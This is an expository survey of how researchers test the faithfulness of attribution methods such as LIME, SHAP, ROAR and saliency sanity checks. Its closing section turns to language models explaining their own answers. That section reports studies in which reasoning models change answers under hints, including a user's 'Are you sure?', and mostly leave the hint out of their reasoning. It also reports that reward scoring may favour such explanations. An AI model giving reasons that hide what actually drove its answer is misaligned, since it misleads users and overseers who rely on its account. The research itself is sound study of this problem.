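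A deletion curve depends only on the order of the features, so attributions of 15, 5 and 2 get the same score as attributions of 100, 5 and 2. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a score that also tests the sizes:

infidelity = average over *I* of [ φ · *I* − ( *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* − *I*) ) ]²

Here *I* is a change to the input, drawn at random from a distribution the tester chooses, and φ is the list of attributions. The product φ · *I* is the drop in output that the attributions predict for that change, and the inner bracket is the actual drop. Lower infidelity is better.

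For the model that needs both features, the tester might remove only the job, only the savings, or both, each a third of the time. Earlier calculations for this model gave each feature a score of 1/2 or 3/8, depending on the method and its settings.

| Removed | Actual drop | Drop predicted by 1/2 each | Drop predicted by 3/8 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job | 1 | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Savings | 1 | 1/2 | 3/8 |
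| Both | 1 | 1 | 3/4 |
| **Infidelity** | | **1/6** | **9/32** |

So 1/2 each is the better explanation by this test, although 2/3 each would be even better, with an infidelity of 1/9. But the ranking depends on the changes the tester chose. Attributions of 1 each would be perfect if she removed only one feature at a time, and any two attributions that add up to 1 would be perfect if she always removed both.

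Yeh and colleagues prove this in general. The explanation with the lowest infidelity is the gradient when the tester makes tiny changes to one feature at a time, the list of resulting drops in output when the tester removes one feature at a time, and the Shapley values when the tester removes sets of features drawn according to SHAP's weights. They present this as a way to unify existing methods and design new ones, but it also means that the tester's choice of distribution largely determines which explanation scores best.

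The meaning of "removed" matters just as much. The attributions of 3/8 came from comparing the applicant with a mixed population, but the test above compares her with someone who has neither a job nor savings. Suppose the tester instead replaces the removed features with those of a random member of that population and averages the outputs. The drops are then 1/2, 1/2 and 3/4. Against these drops, attributions of 3/8 each have a mean squared error of 1/96 and attributions of 1/2 each have 1/48, which reverses the earlier order.

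### Inputs unlike anything in the training data

Like LIME and SHAP, removal tests have the weakness of running the model on inputs unlike its training data. A network's output may fall because a half-blank photograph is unfamiliar, whether or not the missing pixels were important.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much accuracy a network can lose because altered images are unfamiliar to it. Their network classified 76.68% of ordinary test photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the information needed for the task, and the original network failed mainly because the images were unfamiliar.

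Some tests that remove input features can make a useless explanation look faithful. Hooker and colleagues made an artificial dataset with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label. They ranked those four last, the worst possible ranking, yet the model's accuracy still fell quickly as they removed features in that order. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, likewise found that completely random explanations sometimes scored better on a plain removal test than explanations that matched the known answer.

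Text has the same problem, since a handful of selected words is rarely a normal sentence. In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) trained a language model to predict which human-rights articles were at issue in European court cases, then added a training penalty intended to reduce stereotyping. The penalty left predictive performance unchanged but worsened the sufficiency of SHAP explanations in all five training runs, and a version with shuffled word pairs had the same effect. They interpret this as a loss of faithfulness, but the penalty may instead have made the model worse at reading fragments of a case, and either would worsen the sufficiency score.

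### Removing and retraining

Hooker and colleagues' remedy is called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They compute attributions for every image in the training and test sets, replace the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour, and train a new network from scratch on the altered images. Because the new network is trained on such images, the alteration alone should no longer lower its accuracy. A larger drop in accuracy therefore indicates a better attribution method. On the artificial dataset, ROAR correctly identified the worst ranking, because accuracy held steady until the removals reached the four informative features.

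They applied ROAR to 18 variants of attribution methods on three large image datasets, training five networks for each condition. Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, all popular methods, did poorly. Removing the pixels these methods ranked highest lowered accuracy less than removing random pixels. They also did no better than a simple edge-detection filter that doesn't use the network at all. Two other methods, VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, did far better than chance. Both add noise to the image many times and combine the resulting attributions.

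However, ROAR tests a different model from the one the explanation describes. *GANMEX* (2020) notes that the score is more a measure of whether a method finds the key features of the dataset. In the chest X-ray example, if someone erased the side markers from every X-ray and retrained, the new network could learn some other difference between the two collections of images. Its accuracy might hardly fall, and saliency maps would then score poorly on ROAR even if they had correctly exposed the old network's reliance on the markers.

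Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model is not the original. They argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too, and that if accuracy does not fall, the same information may be present elsewhere in the image. If so, a bad ROAR score is much weaker evidence against a method than a good score is for it. A worse-than-random score therefore does not establish that gradients misdescribe the network.

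A good ROAR score doesn't necessarily mean that an explanation is faithful. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) compared two ways of randomly removing half of each bird photograph. After retraining, accuracy was 71% when the missing pixels were scattered and 28% when they formed a single rectangle. Scattered pixels can largely be inferred from their neighbours, whereas a rectangle can cover the whole bird. Neither pattern contained any information about the network, but ROAR gives a better score for a larger drop in accuracy, so it favours explanations that mark compact regions, whatever the network relied on.

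Song and colleagues then blurred the attribution maps of various methods. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the model, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. Across methods, the roughness of the map alone accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in accuracy after retraining. These results also cast doubt on the original ranking. Hooker and colleagues had observed that their two top-ranked methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels spread more widely, so some of the top methods' advantage may come from the shape of what they remove.

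Song and colleagues show the fault with a small example in which the label copies the first of two coin flips and the second flip is irrelevant. One set of attributions marks whichever flip a model relies on, which is the first flip half the time and the second flip the other half. Another set always marks the first flip, regardless of the model. Removing the first flip always destroys the information about the label, so the set that always marks it gets the better ROAR score, although it gives no information about any particular model.

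### Newer remedies

A retrained network can also learn to recognise the shape of the removed region. If an explanation marks a bird exactly, for example, removing those pixels leaves a bird-shaped gap. A variant called ROAD replaces each removed pixel with a noisy estimate based on its neighbours, which makes the gap harder to see, and it does not require retraining. *H-Sets* (2026) chose it over both ROAR and plain deletion for these reasons. But ROAD does not remove the preference for smooth maps. When Song and colleagues tested a version of ROAD with retraining, blurring the maps improved the score in 78 of 81 comparisons.

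Zheng and colleagues train a copy of the network a little further on inputs with random parts missing, so the retraining does not depend on the explanation. They then use this one copy to test every explanation, and never remove a larger share of the input than was missing in that training. Suppose an image has 1,000 patches, an explanation marks 400 of them, and the copy was trained on images with up to 10% missing. The test removes at most 100 of the 400, chosen at random, and averages the results over many such choices.

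To check their score, Zheng and colleagues added increasing amounts of random noise to the output of a good explanation method, so they knew the correct order in advance. Their score recovered this order better than earlier scores did on images, text and time series. Passing this test is a sensible minimum requirement, and plain removal sometimes fails it. But recognising added noise is easier than choosing between two serious methods, and the further training still changes the model. Every explanation is at least tested on the same changed model, which is an improvement on ROAR.

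None of these repairs shows that the network reaches the same output for the same reasons when the input is altered. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) warns that a partly restored image may regain a high score because the network uses different internal features from those behind the original prediction, and checks for this by intervening inside the network.

### How two sound scores can disagree

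Lyu and colleagues found no consensus on how to measure faithfulness. Researchers typically commit to one test, and the results of different studies are often incompatible. The problem persists in recent work. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) reports one comparison of two attribution methods on about 1,480 cases. One method scored better on insertion, the other scored better on two measures of overlap with a marked region, and their deletion scores did not detectably differ. The overlap measures need not agree with a test of faithfulness, because overlap with the region where a person would look is a matter of plausibility. But insertion and deletion are both meant to measure faithfulness, and only insertion showed a difference between the methods.

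In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) systematically analyze such conflicts. They rewrite eight scores in a common form with three parts: the altered inputs, the response that counts as agreement with the explanation, and the rule for combining the results. Six of the eight scores illustrate how these parts vary.

| Score | Altered inputs | What counts as agreement | How results are combined |
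|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Changes drawn from a chosen distribution | Attributions predict the size of the drop | Average squared error |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features, all of one size, replaced | Sets with larger total attributions cause larger drops | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | The input without the rationale | The output falls | One comparison |
| Deletion-curve average | Top-ranked features altered, in sets of several sizes | The output falls | Average |
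| Sufficiency | The rationale alone | The output stays high | One comparison |
| Prediction gap on unimportant features | Random changes to the lower-ranked features | The output barely moves in either direction | Average |

They also prove that any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Their example is a model with four yes-or-no features that outputs 20 when all four are present. Removing features 1, 2, 3 and 4 one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1 respectively. For infidelity they remove one feature at a time, and for the other two scores they treat the two features with the highest attributions as the rationale.

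| Attributions for features 1 to 4 | Rationale | Infidelity (low is better) | Sufficiency (low is better) | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation does better on one test. The attributions 12, 3, 2 and 1 predict the effect of every single removal exactly, but their sufficiency score is very poor because features 1 and 2 alone produce an output of only 1. Feature 1 matters a great deal when the other three features are present, but very little when only feature 2 is. The model does not behave strangely in any obvious way, since adding a feature never lowers its output. Sampling error and unfamiliar inputs cannot explain the conflicting scores either, because the calculations are exact and all 16 combinations are legitimate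 inputs.

### Open choices or bad measurements?

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is "incompletely specified". Everyone requires an explanation to be accurate about the model, but a rationale doesn't make a definite claim that can be checked. "Your job" could mean that the applicant's job was necessary for the decision or that it was sufficient. Until someone decides which is meant, there is no fact about whether the explanation is accurate. Shanklin and colleagues think the explanation's intended use should determine which meaning to choose, and they work through an example from US credit notices.

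Shanklin and colleagues argue that two other sources of disagreement do not explain the differences among their eight scores. The first is that people might have different concepts of faithfulness, for instance if one person requires an explanation to match the network's internal computation and another requires it to match only the network's behaviour. This does not explain the differences because all eight scores compare outputs. The second is that people might agree on what to measure but make errors in measuring it. However, the scores would differ even if everyone calculated them perfectly.

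The four-feature model supports them on the second point. Their case against rival concepts is weaker, because their common form admits only scores that compare a model's outputs on different inputs. This excludes from the start any score based on internal computation, as well as ROAR, which changes the model. They limit their conclusion accordingly.

The common form also cannot tell a reasonable choice from a mistake. Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, audited explanations of malnutrition forecasts for Madagascar. They replaced the top-ranked features with average values and calculated

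fidelity = 1 − |change in output| / |original output|

They read a value near 1 as a sign that removing the features noticeably shifts the prediction, but the formula gives 1 when the prediction does not shift at all. For LIME on a neural network, masking the top three features gave 0.984, which means that the output moved by an average of 1.6%. They took this value to show that the three features were "genuinely important".

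An explanation that always named the same three features, all of them ignored by the model, would get a perfect score of 1 at this step. Ralinirina and colleagues average fidelity with a measure of stability to produce a "Trust Score". The stability measure would not reveal the fault either because, as Yeh and colleagues point out, an explanation that never changes is the most stable one possible.

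Yet the formula fits Shanklin and colleagues' formal conditions. It specifies the altered inputs, a response that counts as agreement, and an average. It would even be a sensible test of the features an explanation ranks lowest, since altering those should change the output only slightly. But Ralinirina and colleagues wanted to know whether the highest-ranked features drive the prediction, and the formula gives a better score when they do not, which is an error whatever purpose is chosen.

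Other scores measure faithfulness badly for subtler reasons. Sarpong and Commey describe a score that checks whether the attributions add up to the difference between the output and the baseline. SHAP values do so by construction, so they pass even when they reveal little about the question at hand. ROAR gives blurred maps better scores, which is a fault under any reading of faithfulness because blurring can make a map more accurate about a particular network only by luck.

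Shanklin and colleagues are right that some disagreement will survive perfect measurement, but a score that disagrees with the others may still be wrong. A tester has to state what she takes the explanation to claim before she can tell whether a score is wrong or measures something different. Stating the claim also shows when unfamiliar inputs are a problem. If the claim is that the applicant would lose the loan with no savings, setting the applicant's savings to 0 is the right test, however few such applicants the network has seen. But if the claim is that a network recognised a bird by its beak, covering the beak with a grey patch also tests how the network reacts to grey patches.

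## Testing explanation methods on networks whose reasons are known or destroyed

Tests that remove parts of an input are hard to interpret because nobody knows what the right explanation is. Researchers can avoid this problem by controlling the network instead. Scrambling a trained network destroys what it learned, so an explanation that stays the same afterward cannot have depended on that learning. Researchers can also build a network that decides for a known reason and check whether the explanation matches that reason.

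### Scrambling the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested saliency maps in two ways. In one test they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and made a new map after each step. In the other they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network on them. That network could only memorise the labels. It matched the shuffled labels on more than 95% of the training images but did no better than chance on new ones. They argue that if an explanation of a CT scan stays the same when the network is trained on shuffled diagnoses, it cannot be explaining how scans relate to diagnoses.

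The plain gradient changed substantially in both tests, as did GradCAM, which uses gradients at a late layer to mark the regions that raise the score for a class. Guided Backpropagation also computes a gradient, but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU unit on the backward pass. Its maps hardly changed as the weights were replaced, and neither did those of Guided GradCAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation's maps by GradCAM's. On the networks with shuffled labels, Guided Backpropagation's maps looked different but still highlighted most of a handwritten digit.

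With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still recognisable after several blocks of layers had been randomised, but the signs of the attributions were scrambled almost at once. Anyone who looked only at pixel brightness would have missed the change in signs.

Several of these maps resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without a trained model. A tiny untrained network can produce the same effect. Given a row of six pixels with brightness 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, the network computes ReLU(−2 × left + right) for each neighbouring pair and adds up the results. For two equal pixels, the sum inside the ReLU is negative, so the output is 0 and a small change to either pixel makes no difference. Only the pair (1, 5) gives a positive number. The gradient is therefore −2 at the third pixel, 1 at the fourth and 0 elsewhere, which marks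 the edge exactly even though the weights are arbitrary. Adebayo and colleagues derive this behaviour for a one-layer network that scans a whole image with a small filter.

Methods that multiply the gradient by the input can also show an outline simply because the input contains one. The black background of a digit image has the value 0, so the product is 0 there whatever the gradient is, and only the digit can appear in the explanation. A reader who sees the outline of the right object may well take it for the network's reason.

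All of these methods use the network's weights, but access to a network's internals does not by itself make an explanation faithful. Guided Backpropagation passes through every layer, yet it produced nearly the same image for a trained network as for one whose weights had been randomized.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found a related difficulty in work on circuits. It compared circuit analyses that differed only in defensible choices of method. With circuit size held fixed, 27% of pairs of analyses disagreed about which band of layers was mainly responsible for a behaviour. For random circuits of the same size, 38% of pairs disagreed, so the real circuits carried some information. When the comparison mixed circuits of all sizes, the random ones looked more stable, but only because a large random circuit touches every component of the network and always supports the same claim.

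### Objections to the scrambling tests

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that the choice of images can make a good method fail a sanity check. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit. A trained network should respond to it, and an untrained one may too, so similar maps for the two networks could both be correct.

Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which training should change the correct explanation. In one task, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation marked only the espresso for the trained network, but both halves for a network with random weights. The plain gradient did the same for both networks, and Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test gives no reason to prefer either method.

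Their example maps show that Guided Backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned. This is little help to someone with an ordinary photograph of one bird, because the method could produce much the same map for a network that had learned nothing.

The measure of similarity causes trouble too. Adebayo and colleagues compared maps partly by structural similarity (SSIM), a score that is close to 1 for images with the same pattern. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point to one factor in its formula:

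(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

Here σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of two maps within a small patch, σ_AB is their covariance, and C is a small constant. Suppose both variances are 1 and C is 0.01. A covariance of 0.5 makes the factor about 0.5, while unrelated maps make it 0.005. A method that ignored the network and output random noise would get nearly the best possible result. Gradients in deep ReLU networks closely resemble noise, which may partly explain their success.

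Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful explanation should keep some of its structure when only the upper layers are randomised. If the lower layers barely respond to the smooth surface of a lake, the upper layers can't respond to it either, so the explanation should still treat the lake as unimportant. Parts of the image that strongly activate the lower layers also tend to stay important. Binder and colleagues prove that if one group of units is at least ten times as active as another of the same size, and random weights make the stronger group push the next unit up, the weaker group pushes it up even more at most about 3% of the time. Many image networks also have skip connections, which copy a signal past a layer unchanged. Randomising one layer of such a network left its scores for 1,000 classes strongly correlated with the originals, so a faithful explanation should also change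 little.

When Binder and colleagues covered parts of photographs with blurred patches, Guided Backpropagation predicted the effects on the network's output much better than the gradient or integrated gradients did, which reverses the order from the scrambling tests. They acknowledge that this test is also imperfect. They would use scrambling only to check whether an explanation depends on the network at all, not to rank the methods that pass.

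*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes two repairs. One averages each map over many slightly altered copies of the input, which reduces the noise. The other drops the comparison between maps and measures how much more disordered the explanation becomes once every weight is random:

score = (entropy after − entropy before) / entropy before

Entropy measures how evenly the map's values spread over their range. If it rises from 4 to 5, the score is 0.25. Pure noise and an edge detector both score about 0 because neither depends on the weights, so this version corrects the fault that Binder and colleagues found. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) applies the score to satellite and aerial images, but it computes entropy from a histogram, which doesn't record where each value is in the map. Shuffling the pixels of every map in the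 same way would therefore make the maps useless and leave the score unchanged.

A method can pass any of these tests and still be wrong. Suppose a program computed the loan applicant's SHAP values correctly and then swapped the numbers for income and balance. Its output would respond to every change in the weights, yet it would mislead nearly every applicant. The requirement that explanations change when the network does also needs careful wording, because an explanation of behaviour ought to stay the same if the bank replaced network B with network C, which computes the same function by different steps. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists the randomisation test as a measure of fidelity, but passing it shows only that the explanation is not generic.

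### Models whose reasons are known

To check whether an explanation is right, researchers need a model whose reasons they can read directly. When Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, they trained decision trees and logistic regressions to classify reviews of books and DVDs, and restricted both so that no prediction used more than ten words. LIME then listed ten words for each prediction, and on average these included over 90% of the words the model had used. Another method, which removed one word at a time, did substantially worse on the trees, where removing a single word often doesn't change the prediction.

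This is a fair first test, but an easy one for LIME. Recall counts only the right words in the list, so if a prediction used four words, LIME could list those four, add six irrelevant ones, and still score 100%. Recall also doesn't measure the size or sign of each attribution. The test is easy, too, because a logistic regression is close to the kind of model that LIME fits.

Carmichael and Scheirer (2021), in *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*, compared the numbers explainers assign with the true contributions to a model's output. They generated 2,000 formulas, each a sum of separate terms, such as *x*₁ + exp(*x*₄) + log(*x*₁*x*₄). Each term's value is its true contribution. LIME and SHAP give one number per feature, so where a term combines several features, the test adds up those features' numbers and compares totals.

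For every method, errors grew with the number of features, the number of interactions, and the number of features in each interaction. SHAP did best. LIME produced an explanation for only 39% of the formulas, against 91% for SHAP, often because its altered inputs fell where the formula is undefined. LIME's average error seemed to fall with more features, but only because the larger formulas it could explain were simple.

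Carmichael and Scheirer also used real data to train models with the same structure of separate terms. In the table, an error of 0 means the explanation's contributions have the right proportions, and an error of 1 means they are unrelated to the true contributions.

| Data | Model | LIME error | SHAP error |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Sum of smooth curves | 0.781 | 0.000 |
| COMPAS | Neural network | 0.062 | 0.001 |
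| Home-equity credit | Sum of smooth curves | 0.949 | 0.003 |
| Home-equity credit | Neural network | 0.193 | 0.001 |
| Handwritten digits | Neural network | 0.253 | 0.049 |

Errors like these can hide a network's use of racial data. One network predicted Boston house prices partly from a measure of the share of black residents in each town. SHAP followed this effect closely, LIME recovered only its average size, and a third method, MAPLE, missed it.

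SHAP's near-perfect scores are less impressive than they look because the test favors it. If a model outputs job × savings, the true contribution for an applicant with both is 1. SHAP gives each feature 3/8, the test adds back the average output of 1/4, and the total is exactly 1. Exact marginal SHAP values always match in this way, so SHAP's errors on the harder formulas must come from estimating the values. But giving 3/4 to the job and 0 to savings would also match, because the test doesn't check how a method divides the credit within an interaction. Reasonable methods disagree most about that division.

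*AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) reports a more recent benchmark, which used ordinary neural networks trained on synthetic data with 20 features, most of them irrelevant to the label. Katakam compared each method's ranking of the features with the ranking implied by the formula that generated the data. When the formula was linear, the correlation was 0.696 for LIME and 0.642 for SHAP. When the formula contained products of features, it fell to 0.230 for LIME and 0.466 for SHAP.

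Part of the fall comes from ties in the true attributions, which lower the maximum score. In the task with products, only three or four features affect the winning class, so most of the true attributions tie at zero. A method that gives every feature a slightly different attribution can score at most about 0.62 to 0.70, compared with 0.76 in the linear task. This lower maximum could explain some of SHAP's decline but not much of LIME's.

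The formula also may not be the right standard. On the tasks with nonlinear formulas, the networks fitted all of their training data, including labels that random noise had made wrong, and got only about 85% of new cases right. They may have used irrelevant features to memorise the wrong labels. If so, an explanation that gave weight to those features would be faithful to the network but would score lower on the benchmark. For this reason, Katakam left out cases that the network misclassified, but a network can use an irrelevant feature and still get the answer right.

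### Planted shortcuts

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested explanation methods on the task developers most often recommend them for. They imagined an engineer who receives a network for detecting arthritis and does not know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the X-rays, and asked whether an explanation could alert her.

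The training images for a single class contained one planted signal: a tag, a pattern of stripes, or a blurred background. The images were X-rays of hands and knees, and photographs of dogs. A network counted as relying on the signal if adding it to other images switched more than 85% of the network's predictions to that class. In clean networks, adding the signal switched less than 10% of predictions.

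When the image contained a tag that the network relied on, the saliency maps marked it. On hand X-rays, the similarity between the maps and an ideal map of the tag alone was 0.65 to 0.81, depending on the method. The methods did not reliably reveal the blur, even to someone looking for it.

An engineer who suspects nothing has a harder problem. If the X-rays she examines have no tag, no map can highlight one. The maps from the two kinds of network did differ on such images, with a similarity below 0.4 for three of the four saliency methods, a level Adebayo and colleagues regard as weak. But she has only one network and no clean copy to compare it with, and nothing in the difference would point her to a tag. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) measures the same ability in another way and argues that some methods may detect unknown shortcuts. Even then, a measurable difference between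 explanations helps her only if she can recognise what it means.

False alarms were also common. When Adebayo and colleagues added the tag to images for a clean network that ignored it, the maps often highlighted the tag. For dog photographs, the gradient map's similarity to the ideal map of the tag was 0.76 for the clean network and 0.71 for the network that relied on the tag. A highlighted tag is therefore only a reason to run a further test, such as DeGrave and colleagues' marker swap.

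Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to rate, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. About half had trained a model before. Some saw only the classifier's predictions. Others also saw a saliency map, the most influential training images, or scores from TCAV, a method that estimates how much a network's output depends on a concept the user has defined.

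When participants had not been warned about possible shortcuts, they gave the networks with a shortcut a median rating of 4 without explanations and 3 with any of the three methods. The explanations made them less confident, but not enough to reject the network. Participants who had been warned gave a median of 2 with TCAV, but still gave 3 with the other two methods. However, TCAV can only test for concepts the user has already thought of. The study did not cover LIME or SHAP.

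### Sets of equally accurate models

The true contributions are unknown for real data, but researchers can still check whether explanations match behaviour. Thackshanaramana had found that models that agree on a decision often get different SHAP rankings. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) tested whether such differences correspond to differences in how the models respond.

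The researchers trained 85 models on each of two datasets and kept those whose error was within 15% of the best. This left 16 models for Californian house prices and 27 for red wine quality. They then shifted one feature at a time and checked whether several relations one might expect held. The table gives the share of checks that failed.

| Expected relation | Houses, SHAP | Houses, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
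|---|---|---|---|---|
| The top-ranked feature moves the prediction more than the bottom-ranked one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| The top two features move it in proportion to their attributions | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |
| Two models with the same top feature respond to it in the same direction | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
| If two models have different top features, each is more sensitive to its own than the other model is | 76% | 72% | 66% | Too few cases |

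The rankings were much better than random, but the sizes of the attributions were a poor guide to the sizes of the effects. SHAP's top features differed between two models in only 10% to 12% of comparisons. When they did, the models' responses usually did not match the difference. Spieker and colleagues suspect that many of these differences come from the explanation method rather than the models.

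LIME almost always ranked the same feature first for every model. That feature may really dominate, or LIME may hide real differences between the models. Spieker and colleagues leave this open. They also caution that a failed check need not mean a faulty explanation. A SHAP explanation can fail a check and still correctly compare an applicant with the average, because SHAP is not meant to predict what a change would do. The neural networks among the 85 models were not accurate enough to be included in either set, so the results cover only tree-based models.

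### From built models to real ones

In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (2023), Carmichael and Scheirer argue that ordinary neural networks contain more interactions, and more complicated ones, than the models in their tests. A method that fails on those models is therefore unlikely to do well on an ordinary network.

That is plausible, but in their own table, LIME's error on the credit data was 0.949 for the sum of smooth curves and 0.193 for the neural network, so the simpler-looking model was harder to explain. A failure on a simple model carries over to a large network only if its cause is also present there. Interactions are present in both, and a linear surrogate cannot represent them. Failures that occur because an altered input makes a formula undefined do not carry over, since a neural network returns a number for any input.

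A method's success on a built network is weaker evidence about other networks than its failure is. Carmichael and Scheirer say that their test can expose poor methods but cannot prove a method faithful for all models. Built networks also tend to have unusually clear reasons. The planted tag sat in one place and was strong enough to decide most predictions alone, whereas a hospital's network might rely slightly on a tag, slightly on the scanner's contrast and mostly on the bones. Adebayo, in the conference talk *Confronting the Faithfulness Challenge with Post-hoc Model Explanations*, says the evidence consistently indicates that post-hoc explanations of large networks trained in the usual way are unfaithful. That judgement uses a definition of faithfulness based on removal, so it has the same problems as removal tests.

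Katakam's benchmark is a small example of results on synthetic data that did not carry over to real data. On the synthetic data with products of features, the best of five methods had a correlation of 0.534 and the worst 0.230. On two real datasets, Katakam had to use ROAR, the remove-and-retrain test, and the scores of all five methods were within 0.01 of each other. The best method on the synthetic data came last on one of the real datasets. The two results do not contradict each other, because ROAR measures a ranking over the whole dataset and not the explanation of a single case. But someone choosing a method for real data could not have relied on the synthetic result.

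A bank could still learn something by testing SHAP on its own data. It could add a meaningless branch code to copies of its loan files, make the code match the outcome, train a new network on them and check whether SHAP ranks the code first. If SHAP misses the code, the bank has a good reason not to use it to look for shortcuts in the original network. If SHAP finds the code, the bank knows that SHAP can reveal a single strong shortcut in data of this kind. The test would not show whether SHAP can explain the refusal of one applicant, which may depend on a subtle combination of her age and balance.

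## Language models that explain their own answers

A bank that decides loans with a language model could ask the model why it refused an applicant instead of using LIME or SHAP. LIME and SHAP may measure the wrong thing, but their scores come from running the model on altered inputs. A self-explanation is more text from the same network, and nothing ensures that it reflects what determined the earlier answer.

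Because models learn to explain from explanations that people wrote, a model that has refused a loan will tend to give the reasons a loan officer would give, whatever actually led to the refusal. Developers have also commonly trained models with a reward model, a second network that scores whole responses by how much people would like them. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, tested whether such scoring favours false explanations. They collected responses in which a hint had changed a model's answer, only some of which disclosed the hint's influence. They had no access to the real reward models, so they used GPT-4o to score the responses, and it strongly favoured those that left the hint out. They acknowledge that this evidence is indirect, but the preference is easy to understand, because a scorer who does not know that the hint changed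 the answer sees one response that wavers and another that argues directly for its conclusion.

*From Plausible to Actionable* points out that a model may give the same applicant a different decision from one run to the next, or a different reason for the same decision, so a single run is weak evidence about whether the model's explanations are faithful.

People are not much better at explaining their own decisions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments from the 1970s in which participants confidently gave reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes.

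### Reasons before and after the answer

Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, separates free-text explanations of a prediction from chain-of-thought reasoning, the steps a model writes before its prediction. A language model takes its own earlier words as input, so the reasons it writes can only have caused its answer if they come before it. For example, a model that has written "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1" can use the written 1 in its next step.

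A model can write out its reasoning before answering and still give the same answer it would have given without it. Lanham and colleagues tested for this in 2023 by cutting a model's reasoning short or inserting mistakes into it. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), their main finding was that how much the answer depended on the written reasoning varied substantially from task to task.

Developers train reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1, to write a long chain of thought before they answer. The final answer often contains a short justification too, so one decision can have two explanations, and users may see only the second.

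### Hints that change the answer

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found a way to detect when a model's explanation leaves out something that influenced its answer, without knowing how the model works. They gave models multiple-choice questions preceded by solved examples in which the correct answer always came first. The models then chose the first option more often, but their explanations generally gave reasons based on the option's content and did not mention the pattern.

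Chua and Evans applied the same idea to reasoning models. In one example, the model must name the culture, once known as the temple-mound builders, that lived mainly on maize and squash. Without a hint, it correctly answers "Mississippian", but it switches to "Hohokam" when the researchers add that a Stanford professor thinks that is the answer. A second language model then judges whether the chain of thought describes the professor's influence on the answer, rather than just repeating the professor's opinion.

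The study tested three reasoning models and seven kinds of hint. The table gives the share of switched answers for which the model described the hint's influence.

| Hint | Qwen | Gemini | DeepSeek-R1 | Best model not trained for reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 47% | 68% | 59% | 13% |
| A black square that marked the right option in earlier examples | 17% | 35% | 25% | 3% |
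| A long argument for one option | 16% | 47% | 34% | 2% |
| A wrong answer inserted as the model's own earlier reply | 10% | 0% | 6% | 0% |

Every model scored near zero when the hint was a user replying "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?" Such replies may be the most common of these influences in ordinary use.

Models switched answers 1% to 5% of the time through randomness or sensitivity to wording, and around 10% to 30% of the time when given hints. A few of the switches probably had nothing to do with the hint, so the explanations for them were right not to mention it.

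Later in 2025, Chen and colleagues ran a similar test with six kinds of hint. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. DeepSeek-R1's rate was higher in the professor test, so these rates depend on the hints used as well as on the model. Young also describes a logic-puzzle experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

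Young then extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models, including several released in late 2025 and early 2026. Each answered 498 questions with and without the six kinds of hint, and the hints changed 10,276 answers. The share of changed answers whose reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method and model family predicted this share better than model size did.

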